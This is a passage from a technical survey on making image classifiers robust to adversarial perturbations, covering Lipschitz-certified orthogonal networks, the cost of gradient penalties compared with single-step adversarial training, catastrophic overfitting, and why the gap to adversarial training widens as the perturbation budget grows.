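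A known bound on the constant yields a guarantee. Let the margin M be the score of the predicted class minus the next highest score, and let L be an upper bound on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the vector of scores. Moving the input a distance r changes that vector by at most Lr. The attacker does best to lower the leading score and raise the other by the same amount. If each moves by a, the score vector moves by √(a² + a²) = √2 · a and the margin falls by 2a, so the margin falls by at most √2 · Lr. No ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

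M / (√2 · L)

can change the answer. If M = 0.5 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.354, or about 90/255. If the only known bound were L = 36, as in the example of imperfectly orthogonal layers, the same margin would certify a radius of just 0.01.

Multiplying the final layer by 10 multiplies both M and L by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged. Inflating the class scores, which can hide a network's gradients, therefore does not affect the certificate. Computing the certificate requires no attack and only one pass through the network.

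A large margin does not show that a network is robust unless the network's Lipschitz constant is also known. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues compare a conventional ResNet-56 with a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The conventional network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The constrained network has a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24.

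Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large. The definition requires correct classification because a network can be confident and stable in a wrong prediction.

### Layers that are orthogonal by construction

This certificate requires layers that are orthogonal to within rounding error. Most later methods compute W from unrestricted parameters θ by a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, instead of nudging W towards orthogonality. Gradient descent acts on θ, so it can't break the constraint.

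Two of these formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley transform is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

For two inputs, A has zeros on its diagonal and a and −a off it. The transform gives a rotation whose angle depends on a, and is 90 degrees when a = 1. The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also gives a rotation, by a radians. In both cases, multiplying by W preserves every vector's length exactly, whatever θ is.

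Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because the operation on the whole image has to be orthogonal, not just the kernel's weights. Trockman and Kolter (2021) take the Fourier transform of the image and the kernel, which turns a convolution that wraps around at the edges into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency. They then use the Cayley transform to make each matrix orthogonal. Singla and Feizi's skew-orthogonal convolutions (SOC), also from 2021, use the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution, which they compute by applying the convolution repeatedly and adding up the terms of the series. Stopping after a finite number of terms leaves a small error, and the network has to repeat these convolutions every time it classifies an image.

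Other constructions build larger kernels from small orthogonal matrices. *Parseval Convolution Operators and Neural Networks* (2024) does this to make convolutions exactly Parseval. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduces the BRO layer, which uses W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ. This matrix flips the sign of the input's component in the subspace spanned by the columns of θ and leaves the rest unchanged. θ can have few columns, which reduces the computation.

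Even if every weight matrix is orthogonal, the activation function can keep a network from reaching its Lipschitz bound. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which shortens the vector of a layer's values. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort in 2019 to avoid this. It divides the values into small groups and sorts each group, which changes their order but not the vector's length. With groups of two, GroupSort is also called MaxMin, and it turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1).

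The absolute value function shows the difference between sorting and ReLU. A first layer can map a number x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2) with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Sorting turns this pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and multiplying by the weights (1/√2, −1/√2) gives |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1. ReLU instead gives (x/√2, 0) for positive x and (0, −x/√2) for negative x, so final weights of length 1 can produce at most |x|/2 for both signs. Every such layer halves the slope, but the Lipschitz bound stays at 1.

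Anil and colleagues proved that networks of GroupSort layers with suitable norm constraints can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and doesn't carry over directly to the ℓ2 norm used for certificates. They also cite a 2025 proof that ReLU networks regain this ability with residual connections.

An orthogonal network still needs large margins. Because its scores can't change quickly, ordinary cross-entropy may leave many correctly classified images close to the boundary. A common remedy is to subtract an offset, typically √2 times the target radius, from the correct class's score during training. The correct class must then outscore the others by that amount for the image to count as correctly classified. The BRO method adds a loss that reduces the reward for margins already well above the target, so that training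 concentrates on other images.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best recent results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which keeps square weight matrices orthogonal throughout training by multiplying each one by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix at every update. These updates move along the set of orthogonal matrices, whereas Parseval training steps off the set and then takes a much smaller step back. Because the updates are small, two to four terms of the exponential's power series after the identity usually suffice. Once per epoch, the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove accumulated errors.

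LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves the length of every input only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel just shifts the image, so they shift a quarter of the channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mix the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

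These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, as Hu and colleagues report them. The upper rows use only the original training images, and the lower rows add images from a generative model:

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRO | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
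| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Cayley, extra images | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| SOC, extra images | 86.6% | 78.2% | 67.0% | 54.1% |
| Lipschitz penalty, extra images | 86.7% | 78.1% | 67.0% | 54.2% |
| BRO, extra images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, extra images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without extra images, AOL, a layer that is only almost orthogonal, has the highest accuracy at 108/255 but the lowest clean accuracy. With extra images, the choice of layer makes little difference. Four methods are within half a point of each other at 108/255, and one of them penalizes the Lipschitz constant instead of using an exactly orthogonal layer. Cayley layers score over 22 points higher at 108/255 with extra images than without, but the network is also about three times larger, so the gain can't be attributed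 to the images alone. Soft control of layer norms can therefore work about as well as exact orthogonality if one also trains for larger margins and computes the resulting bound, neither of which was part of Parseval training.

On CIFAR-100, the largest LipNeXt certifies 55.2% of images at a radius of 36/255 and 28.3% at 108/255. On ImageNet, with two billion weights, it certifies 41.2% at 36/255 and has 57.0% clean accuracy. A version trained for a radius of 1 certifies 22.4%. Transformers have not matched these results, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

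### Certified radii and attack budgets

A radius of 36/255 looks larger than the usual budget of 8/255, but the first is an ℓ2 length and the second an ℓ∞ limit. For CIFAR-10 images and a network with a constant of 1, the sizes compare as follows:

| ℓ2 radius | Change if spread over all 3,072 values | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 = 0.14 | 0.65 levels each | 0.20 |
| 72/255 = 0.28 | 1.3 levels each | 0.40 |
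| 108/255 = 0.42 | 1.9 levels each | 0.60 |
| 0.5, usual ℓ2 budget | 2.3 levels each | 0.71 |
| 1.74, contains ℓ∞ 8/255 | 8 levels each | 2.46 |

The largest radius in the results is below the usual ℓ2 budget. A certificate of 36/255 guarantees protection against ℓ∞ attacks only up to 0.65/255. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, which has about 150,000 values, the same ℓ2 radius guarantees protection only against changes of less than 0.1/255 per value.

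Empirical accuracy can only overstate true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy can only understate it, because a Lipschitz bound can be loose. The leading adversarially trained model on RobustBench has 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 0.42. This difference may be partly real and partly due to the looseness of LipNeXt's certificates, and separating the two would at least require attacking LipNeXt at the same budget. Adversarially trained networks have no useful Lipschitz guarantee, because the product of their layers' norms is normally enormous.

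Randomized smoothing can certify adversarially trained networks, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. Hu and colleagues say it requires thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image.

Even a deterministic certificate is valid only if the program computes it correctly. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the reference code for GloRo, an earlier certified training method, that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Like the power method's underestimates, rounding can invalidate a certificate whose proof assumes exact arithmetic, and LipNeXt trains in reduced precision to save time.

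## Training cost compared with single-step adversarial training

Parseval regularization works only on the weights. Nearly all the other substitutes for adversarial training compute input gradients, and most differentiate them a second time. Whether these penalties save time depends on how many attack steps the adversarial training uses. Published comparisons mostly use between 3 and 30, but work from 2019 and 2020 showed that one step can be enough. The penalties can save far less time when compared with single-step training.

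### Counting network passes

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measure cost by the number of passes through the network for each batch, where a forward pass and a backward pass count as one each. They also timed their Swin Transformer on eight V100 GPUs:

| Training | Passes | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty, double backpropagation | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, PGD-3 | 8 | 2.94 |

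The times are almost exactly proportional to the number of passes, at about 0.37 seconds each. The penalty takes 63% as long as three-step adversarial training.

Each attack step takes two passes, and so does the weight update, so PGD-k takes 2(k + 1) passes per batch. This gives 62 passes for 30 steps, 16 for seven, 8 for three and 4 for one. Single-step adversarial training therefore takes one pass fewer than the gradient penalty, and should take about 1.5 seconds per batch on the same GPUs. Etmann describes double backpropagation as four passes, which would make the two methods equal, but the measured time fits five passes better.

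Double backpropagation also needs more memory because it has to keep the intermediate values of both the forward and the backward pass until it has updated the weights. An attack can discard its intermediate values after every step.

Total training time also depends on the number of batches. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, which cut each run from 300 epochs to 100, or from roughly three weeks to one. This saved more time than replacing the attack with a penalty.

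### Training times of the substitutes

Finlay and Oberman trained their CIFAR-10 networks on a single GeForce 1080 Ti. Ordinary training took 2.06 hours, training with the stronger ℓ1 gradient penalty took 5.15 hours, and seven-step adversarial training at 8/255 took 12.10 hours. Their finite-difference method needs five passes: a forward and a backward pass to find the gradient, a forward pass at the shifted image, and a backward pass from each of the two losses. Ordinary training needs two, which fits the measured 2.5-fold increase in time. Each of the seven attack steps added about 1.4 hours, so single-step adversarial training would have taken about 3.5 hours, less than training with the penalty.

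On ImageNet, with four GPUs, training with the stronger penalty took 33.87 hours, compared with 20.30 hours for ordinary training. Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used it on ImageNet.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for CURE and around ten for a strong attack. Their count includes computing the penalty but not differentiating it with respect to the weights. When Srinivas and colleagues timed whole epochs, CURE took as long as PGD-3, about five times as long as ordinary training. Most of CURE's saving therefore comes from fine-tuning for only 20 epochs, which take as long as about 100 ordinary epochs. But adversarial training can also start from a trained network, so the short schedule is not an advantage of the penalty itself.

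Qin and colleagues report the largest speed-up. On 128 TPUv3 cores, their ImageNet network for 4/255 took 7 hours to train with LLR and 36 hours with 30-step adversarial training, for 110 epochs each. If training time is proportional to the number of passes through the network, three-step adversarial training would have taken about 4.6 hours and single-step about 2.3. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained a highly robust network with three steps at the same perturbation budget, so the fivefold speed-up is partly due to the baseline's large number of attack steps. LLR also has more to tune than adversarial training, including the weights of its penalty terms.

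Parseval training adds very little computation. It corrects each layer using only the weights, so the added work does not grow with the batch size. For a weight matrix W with n rows and m columns, the correction requires computing WWᵀW, which takes about 2n²m multiplications. The forward and backward passes together take about 3nm for every position in every image. In the widest layers of a WideResNet-28-10, which have 640 channels and 8 × 8 positions, the correction adds about 5% for a batch of 128 images. Applying it to a random 30% of the rows, as Cisse and colleagues did, reduces this to about 0.5%. Parseval training clearly takes less computation than single-step adversarial training, but its published results are for one-step attacks with very small perturbations.

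### Free adversarial training

The backward pass that updates the weights can also produce the input gradient, at almost no extra cost. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, use this to run an attack without any additional passes. The program keeps a perturbation δ and does the following m times with each batch:

1. It runs the network forwards and backwards on x + δ, which gives the gradients for the weights and for the pixels.
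2. It updates the weights.
3. It adds ε times the sign of the pixel gradient to δ and clips the result to the budget.

Each batch starts from the final δ of the previous batch. Because the program repeats every batch m times, it divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training.

Shafahi and colleagues trained WideResNet-32-10s on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 8/255 and attacked them using 20-step PGD with ten restarts:

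| Training | Clean | Attacked | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.41% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 40.73% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.33% | 785 |
| Adversarial, PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.53% | 5,418 |

With eight repeats, free training matched seven-step PGD adversarial training (PGD-7) in about a seventh of the time. On CIFAR-100, it was more accurate than PGD-7 on both clean images (62.13% against 59.87%) and images attacked with 100-step PGD (25.58% against 22.52%).

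The ImageNet results were less favourable to free training. At 4/255, a ResNet-50 with free training kept 31.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD, while one trained with two-step PGD kept 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long to train. A ResNet-152 with free training kept 36.0%, but took 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50 with free training.

### One attack step from a random start

Researchers had long dismissed training on FGSM images because the resulting networks failed under PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that this training could work if the attack started from a random point within the budget. Their method computes the gradient at that point, takes one step of 1.25ε along its sign, clips the result to the budget and updates the weights, which takes four passes in total.

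They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 using one RTX 2080 Ti, and attacked it at 8/255 using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. Every run in this table used half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls once during a short schedule:

| Training | Attack step | Clean | Attacked | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
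| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 8/255 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Adversarial, PGD-7 | not listed | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

PGD-7 training with the same fast schedule reaches 4.6 points higher robust accuracy than Wong and colleagues' method, but takes 5.7 times as long. Wong and colleagues say their method is as effective as PGD training, and it does match the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD.

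Wong and colleagues also measured the time each method needs to reach 45% robust accuracy. Single-step training took 6.3 minutes, while PGD-7 and free training each took about 17.5 minutes. An epoch took 13.1 seconds with free training, 25.4 with one attack step and 104.9 with seven, close to the ratio of 2 to 4 to 16 expected from the pass counts. The original PGD-7 code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. The shorter schedule, faster arithmetic and a different network together made PGD-7 about 280 times faster, so they account for most of the reduction from days to minutes. Replacing seven attack steps with one made training another 2.8 times faster.

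Single-step adversarial training produces real robustness, at least on small networks. Wong and colleagues tested two small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, which proves whether any perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. At a budget of 0.1, the method verified 96.8% of the images as robust for single-step training and 96.7% for PGD training.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues' single-step training of a ResNet-50 took 12.1 hours on four GPUs and gave 43.4% top-one accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255. Free training took 52.2 hours and gave 43.3% and 31.1%. Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty took 33.9 hours with the same architecture, also on four GPUs, and gave 47% at 2/255, but in top-five accuracy, a more lenient measure. The GPUs and attacks differ, and the penalty used the ℓ2 norm, which does not match an ℓ∞ attack. Even so, single-step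 training appears to have given more robustness in less time.

Two papers allow a closer comparison because both tested 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255. The gradient-penalized network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy after 300 epochs. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) reports 78.0% and 41.5% for single-step training with a random start after 30 epochs. Training with the gradient penalty took about 12 times as many passes in total and gave slightly less robustness, although a shorter schedule might have worked nearly as well.

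### How single-step training collapses

In single-step training, accuracy under PGD can rise for many epochs and then fall to zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under the one-step training attack keeps rising. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. In Li and Yu's tests, a network trained with FGSM starting from the clean image ended with 88.6% accuracy on clean images, 78.4% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

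The collapse develops roughly as follows:

1. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear within the budget. The one-step attack finds an image close to the worst one, and training on it makes the network more robust.
2. The attack jumps the full length of the budget. Training lowers the loss where the jump lands but not at the points along the way.
3. The network starts to bend the loss, so that it rises and falls again before the end of the jump. The gradient at the starting point no longer leads to the worst perturbation.
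4. The attacked images become easy to classify, so the training loss falls. Nothing in the objective discourages the bend, and further training can strengthen it.

Suppose the correct class leads by 2 on the clean image and by 1 after a jump of 8 brightness levels, but trails by 1 after 4 levels. FGSM tests only the 8-level jump, so it misses the misclassification at 4 levels. PGD with steps of 2 levels finds it in its second step. Li and Yu found that the local linearity error rose sharply during training just when robust accuracy collapsed. With TRADES, which attacks in several steps, the linearity error stayed negligible throughout.

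The collapse depends on the perturbation budget, the step size and the length of training. Wong and colleagues' 15-epoch ImageNet runs did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a random start prevents the collapse in short runs but only delays it in longer ones. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) showed that a random start does not prevent the collapse at larger budgets. A second attack step does not always prevent it either, since the two-step CIFAR-10 networks of Qin and colleagues also ended with no robust accuracy.

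Single-step adversarial training can collapse, and guarding against this takes extra work that pass counts leave out. One safeguard is to measure PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stop when it drops. Wong and colleagues used this check to stop FGSM training that started from the clean image before it collapsed, but the network reached only 38.86% robust and 71.14% clean accuracy. They say their method has very few settings to tune, yet a step size of 10/255 gave their best single-step result and 16/255 gave no robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that a gradient penalty needs no random start, although theirs needed smooth activations and a careful choice of optimizer.

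### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suspected that the attacked images have to cover the whole perturbation budget. An FGSM attack from the clean image changes almost every value by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing the variation in the size of the changes from ten-step PGD training. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for the standard version, so this variation does not seem to be essential.

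They proposed instead that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. Suppose a value starts at a random point between −ε and ε, and the attack then raises it by α and clips it at ε. If it started low enough, it ends short of ε. Assuming that the direction of the step does not depend on the starting point, the root-mean-square change per value is:

| Step α | Average change | Robust accuracy in Wong and colleagues' test |
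|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.82ε | 44.01% |
| 1.25ε | 0.89ε | 46.06% |
| 2ε | ε | 0.00% |

A shorter perturbation keeps the attack where the linear approximation is more accurate. For a smooth loss, the approximation error grows with the square of the distance, so shortening the perturbation from ε to 0.82ε reduces the error by about a third. A step of 2ε removes this benefit because it moves every value to the edge of the budget, wherever it started.

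This also explains the failure at larger budgets. The random start shortens the perturbation only by a fixed proportion, so at a budget of 16/255 with a step of 1.25ε, the average change is still about 14 levels, well above the 8 levels at which training from the clean image had already collapsed.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different explanation, that the random start allows a network to recover after a collapse. To test this, training used FGSM from the clean image and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times but still reached a useful level of robustness. Training with a random start but without the switch to PGD failed after about 15,000 batches.

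### Smoothness penalties as repairs

If a bend in the loss causes the collapse, a penalty on bending should prevent it. Smoothness penalties therefore returned as additions to a short attack, having first appeared as replacements for a long one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's version, GradAlign, compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point x + η within the budget:

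Ω = 1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) )

GradAlign minimizes the loss on the attacked images plus λ · Ω, where Ω is one minus the cosine between the two gradients. If the loss is linear, the gradients are the same and Ω is zero. For gradients of (3, −1) and (3, 1), the cosine is 0.8 and Ω is 0.2. Multiplying either gradient by ten does not change Ω, so unlike the CURE penalty, Ω does not fall when the gradients only shrink. Its drawback is that GradAlign needs double backpropagation.

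Li and Yu's method, SEAT, penalizes the same gap as LLR, but at the perturbation that a one-step attack produces:

λ · | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |

with λ = 0.5. Their attack maximizes the lead of a wrong class plus this penalty, so it favours perturbations that are harmful and also expose a bend. One version adds flooding, which replaces the attacked loss L with |L − b| + b. When L falls below b, this reverses the direction of training and stops the loss from approaching zero.

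Li and Yu compared these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using an 18-layer residual network:

| Training | Minutes per epoch | Epochs | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 1.3 | 30 | 78.0% | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| GradAlign | 3.3 | 30 | 79.5% | 46.8% | 44.1% |
| SEAT | 1.5 | 30 | 79.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% |
| SEAT with flooding | 1.5 | 30 | 78.9% | 50.9% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, PGD-7 | 5.4 | 100 | 78.0% | 43.9% | 43.4% |
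| TRADES, 10 steps | 13.2 | 100 | 81.0% | 49.0% | 46.4% |

GradAlign raises robust accuracy by 2.6 points under AutoAttack but makes each epoch 2.5 times as long. If single-step training takes four passes, GradAlign takes the equivalent of ten. PGD-3 takes eight, so one could train with three-step attacks instead and use less computation.

SEAT adds only 0.2 minutes per epoch. Double backpropagation would normally add more, so the implementation may treat the gradient in the penalty as a constant when updating the weights. Removing the penalty does lower AutoAttack accuracy, from 45.8% to 42.2%.

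Li and Yu claim to match ten-step adversarial training with 3% of the compute. Each epoch uses 11% as much compute as an epoch of TRADES, and the rest of the saving comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 100. Whether the method matches TRADES depends on the attack, since SEAT with flooding scores 1.9 points higher under PGD but 0.6 points lower under AutoAttack.

The multi-step baselines in this comparison look unreliable. PGD-7 has 43.9% accuracy under PGD, but Wong and colleagues measured 50.69% for PGD-7 with the same architecture, number of attack steps and number of restarts. Li and Yu also report that the PGD-7 network has 37.9% accuracy under Square Attack and 43.4% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so a network's accuracy can't be higher under AutoAttack at the same budget. The two tests may have used different networks or settings. The experiment is therefore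 better evidence that the penalties improve single-step training than that they match multi-step training.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed ELLE, their 2024 penalty, to avoid double backpropagation. It picks two random points a and b within the budget and a random point on the line between them, and penalizes

( ℓ(ta + (1 − t)b) − t·ℓ(a) − (1 − t)·ℓ(b) )²

where t is between 0 and 1. On a straight line, the middle value would be the weighted average of the other two. If the loss is 0.2 at a, 0.4 at b and 0.7 halfway between them, the gap is 0.4 and the penalty 0.16. ELLE uses only values of the loss, so ordinary backpropagation is enough, although evaluating the three points still adds passes.

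A model trained without collapse can still be less robust than one trained with a longer attack. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' tests at 16/255, LLR and CURE kept some robustness but trailed ten-step PGD training by more than 6 points.

Linearity may also not be the right target. In experiments with a simple network, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found that high local linearity might be enough to prevent collapse but is not necessary. The paper also added a penalty inspired by Parseval networks to FGSM training, pushing the weight matrices towards orthogonality to study how orthogonal weights relate to local linearity.

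### Noise in place of a penalty

Adding random noise is a repair that takes less computation than GradAlign. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) aimed to match the effect of GradAlign with little or no extra computation. It first compared class scores instead of gradients, using attacked images made from a clean image and from a noisy copy. It then dropped the comparison and kept only the noise, which performed competitively.

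N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), treats noise as a form of data augmentation, not as part of the attack. It draws η uniformly from a range −k to k that may be wider than the budget, and trains on

x + η + α · sign(∇ℓ(x + η))

without clipping the result to the budget. This takes four passes, the same as FGSM with a random start, and leaves only the noise range and the step size to choose.

N-FGSM also challenges the idea that short perturbations prevent collapse. With noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, the root-mean-square change per value is about 1.5ε, or 12 levels at a budget of 8/255, which is larger than the FGSM perturbation that leads to collapse. However, the step from the noisy image is still ε long, so the linear approximation has to hold only over that distance. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) attributes the method's success to the missing projection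 and the stronger perturbation, but argues that none of the existing fixes adequately explains the mechanism of collapse.

Other fixes choose a better starting point for the attack, by learning one or by reusing information from earlier epochs. These can need a lot of memory. Storing one perturbation per training image, at four bytes per value, takes about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 but about 770 gigabytes for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels.

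Work on single-step training has continued into 2026. *SORA* still describes Wong and colleagues' random-start recipe with a step of 10/255, and uses GradAlign with λ = 0.2 for every architecture and dataset. No published work seems to compare a gradient penalty with N-FGSM on the same Swin Transformer, the kind of network on which the penalty has done best.

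## Why the gap to adversarial training grows with the perturbation budget

Each difference in this table is a substitute's robust accuracy minus that of adversarial training, in percentage points, so a negative number means adversarial training did better. The gradient-penalty results come from Finlay and Oberman for the ResNeXt-34 and from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues for the other two networks. The first two CURE rows come from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, the SOAR row from Ma and colleagues, and the first two LLR rows from Qin and colleagues. The last two rows come from Abad Rocamora and colleagues.

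| Substitute | Data | Budgets | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parseval network | CIFAR-10 | signal-to-noise ratio 50, 45, 40, 33 | +1.9, +1.5, −5.0, −15.8 |
| Gradient penalty, ResNeXt-34 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 8/255 | −1.7, −12.7 |
| Gradient penalty, Swin Transformer | ImageNet | 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 | −0.4, −1.2, −4.5 |
| Gradient penalty, 18-layer residual network | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | −2.5 |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | −7.4 |
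| CURE, WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | −4.4 |
| SOAR | CIFAR-10 | 4/255, 6/255, 8/255 | −7.5, −16.4, −20.7 |
| LLR, WideResNet-40-8 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | +3.0 |
| LLR, ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 4/255, 16/255 | +7.3, −0.2 |
| LLR, one search step | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 16/255 | −4.8, −7.9 |
| CURE, same tests | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 16/255 | −3.4, −6.5 |

In every row with more than one budget, the substitute does worse relative to adversarial training as the budget grows. But even at the same budget, 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the differences range from +3.0 to −20.7 points, partly because the attacks and baselines vary from row to row.

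### The error of a straight-line estimate

A gradient penalty estimates the attacked loss by extrapolating linearly from the loss on the clean image. A logistic classifier shows how quickly this estimate becomes inaccurate. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and the absolute values of the weights add up to 10. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can then cut the lead by up to 10ε. The loss is log(1 + e^(−lead)), which is 0.127 on the clean image. It initially rises by 0.119, the probability of the wrong class, per unit drop in the lead. The first-order estimate of the attacked loss is therefore 0.127 + 0.119 · 10ε.

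| ε | Lead after attack | True worst loss | First-order estimate | Error | Share of the rise missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.015 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.246 | 0.067 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.365 | 0.328 | 58% |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.485 | 0.829 | 70% |

When the budget grows fourfold, from ε = 0.05 to ε = 0.2, the error grows about 22-fold. If the curvature were constant, the error would grow as the square of the budget, which is 16-fold. It grows faster than this because the curvature, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the lead, rises from 0.105 at a lead of 2 to 0.25 at a lead of 0. At ε = 0.2 the attacker brings the image exactly to the decision boundary, but the estimate of 0.365 is the loss of an image that still has a lead of 0.8.

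Adversarial training avoids this error in this example. The scores are linear in the input, so a single FGSM step finds the worst perturbation, and training uses the true loss there, 0.693. In a deep network the scores are nonlinear too, which makes the linear estimate of the loss less reliable and the worst perturbation harder to find.

Including the curvature at the clean image would raise the estimate at ε = 0.2 to 0.575, removing about two thirds of the error. Even an exact second-order penalty would therefore fall short at this budget. This fits Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training has effects that a second-order analysis does not capture.

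The error hardly matters for small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size, but they saw little sign of this at a budget of about 1.3/255. There, a network's average gradient norm almost completely determined its vulnerability, regardless of how it was trained. Recent theory also limits the equivalence to small budgets. Bungert and Schmitt (2026) and Lunk and colleagues (2026) derive a gradient penalty from adversarial training only as the budget shrinks to zero.

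Finlay and Oberman estimated the remainder for CIFAR-10 networks at two ℓ2 distances from the image:

| Training | Remainder at 0.5 | Remainder at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.80 | 3.13 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

At the shorter distance, the remainder for the network trained with the weaker penalty matches that of the network adversarially trained at 2/255, but at the longer distance it is more than 50% larger. Even at the longer distance, the network trained with the stronger penalty has a loss as close to linear as that of the network adversarially trained at 8/255, and its largest gradient norm is smaller (1.33 compared with 2.52). A heavy enough penalty can therefore keep the loss nearly linear well away from the image, but this network misclassified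 20.31% of clean images, compared with 16.33% for the adversarially trained one.

### Why a heavier penalty does not close the gap

If the first-order estimate is too low, one could simply multiply the penalty. In the logistic example, a factor of 2.4 corrects the estimate at ε = 0.2 for an image with a lead of 2. Other images need different factors:

| Lead on clean image | True rise in loss | First-order rise | Factor needed |
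|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 0.238 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 1.434 | 1.000 | 1.4 |
| −2 | 1.891 | 1.762 | 1.1 |

A factor of 2.4 is too small for images that the classifier gets right by a wide margin and far too large for those it gets wrong. At a lead of −2, the penalty would add 4.2 to the loss, while a real attack adds 1.9. The classifier already gets that image wrong, so flattening the loss around it does not improve robust accuracy.

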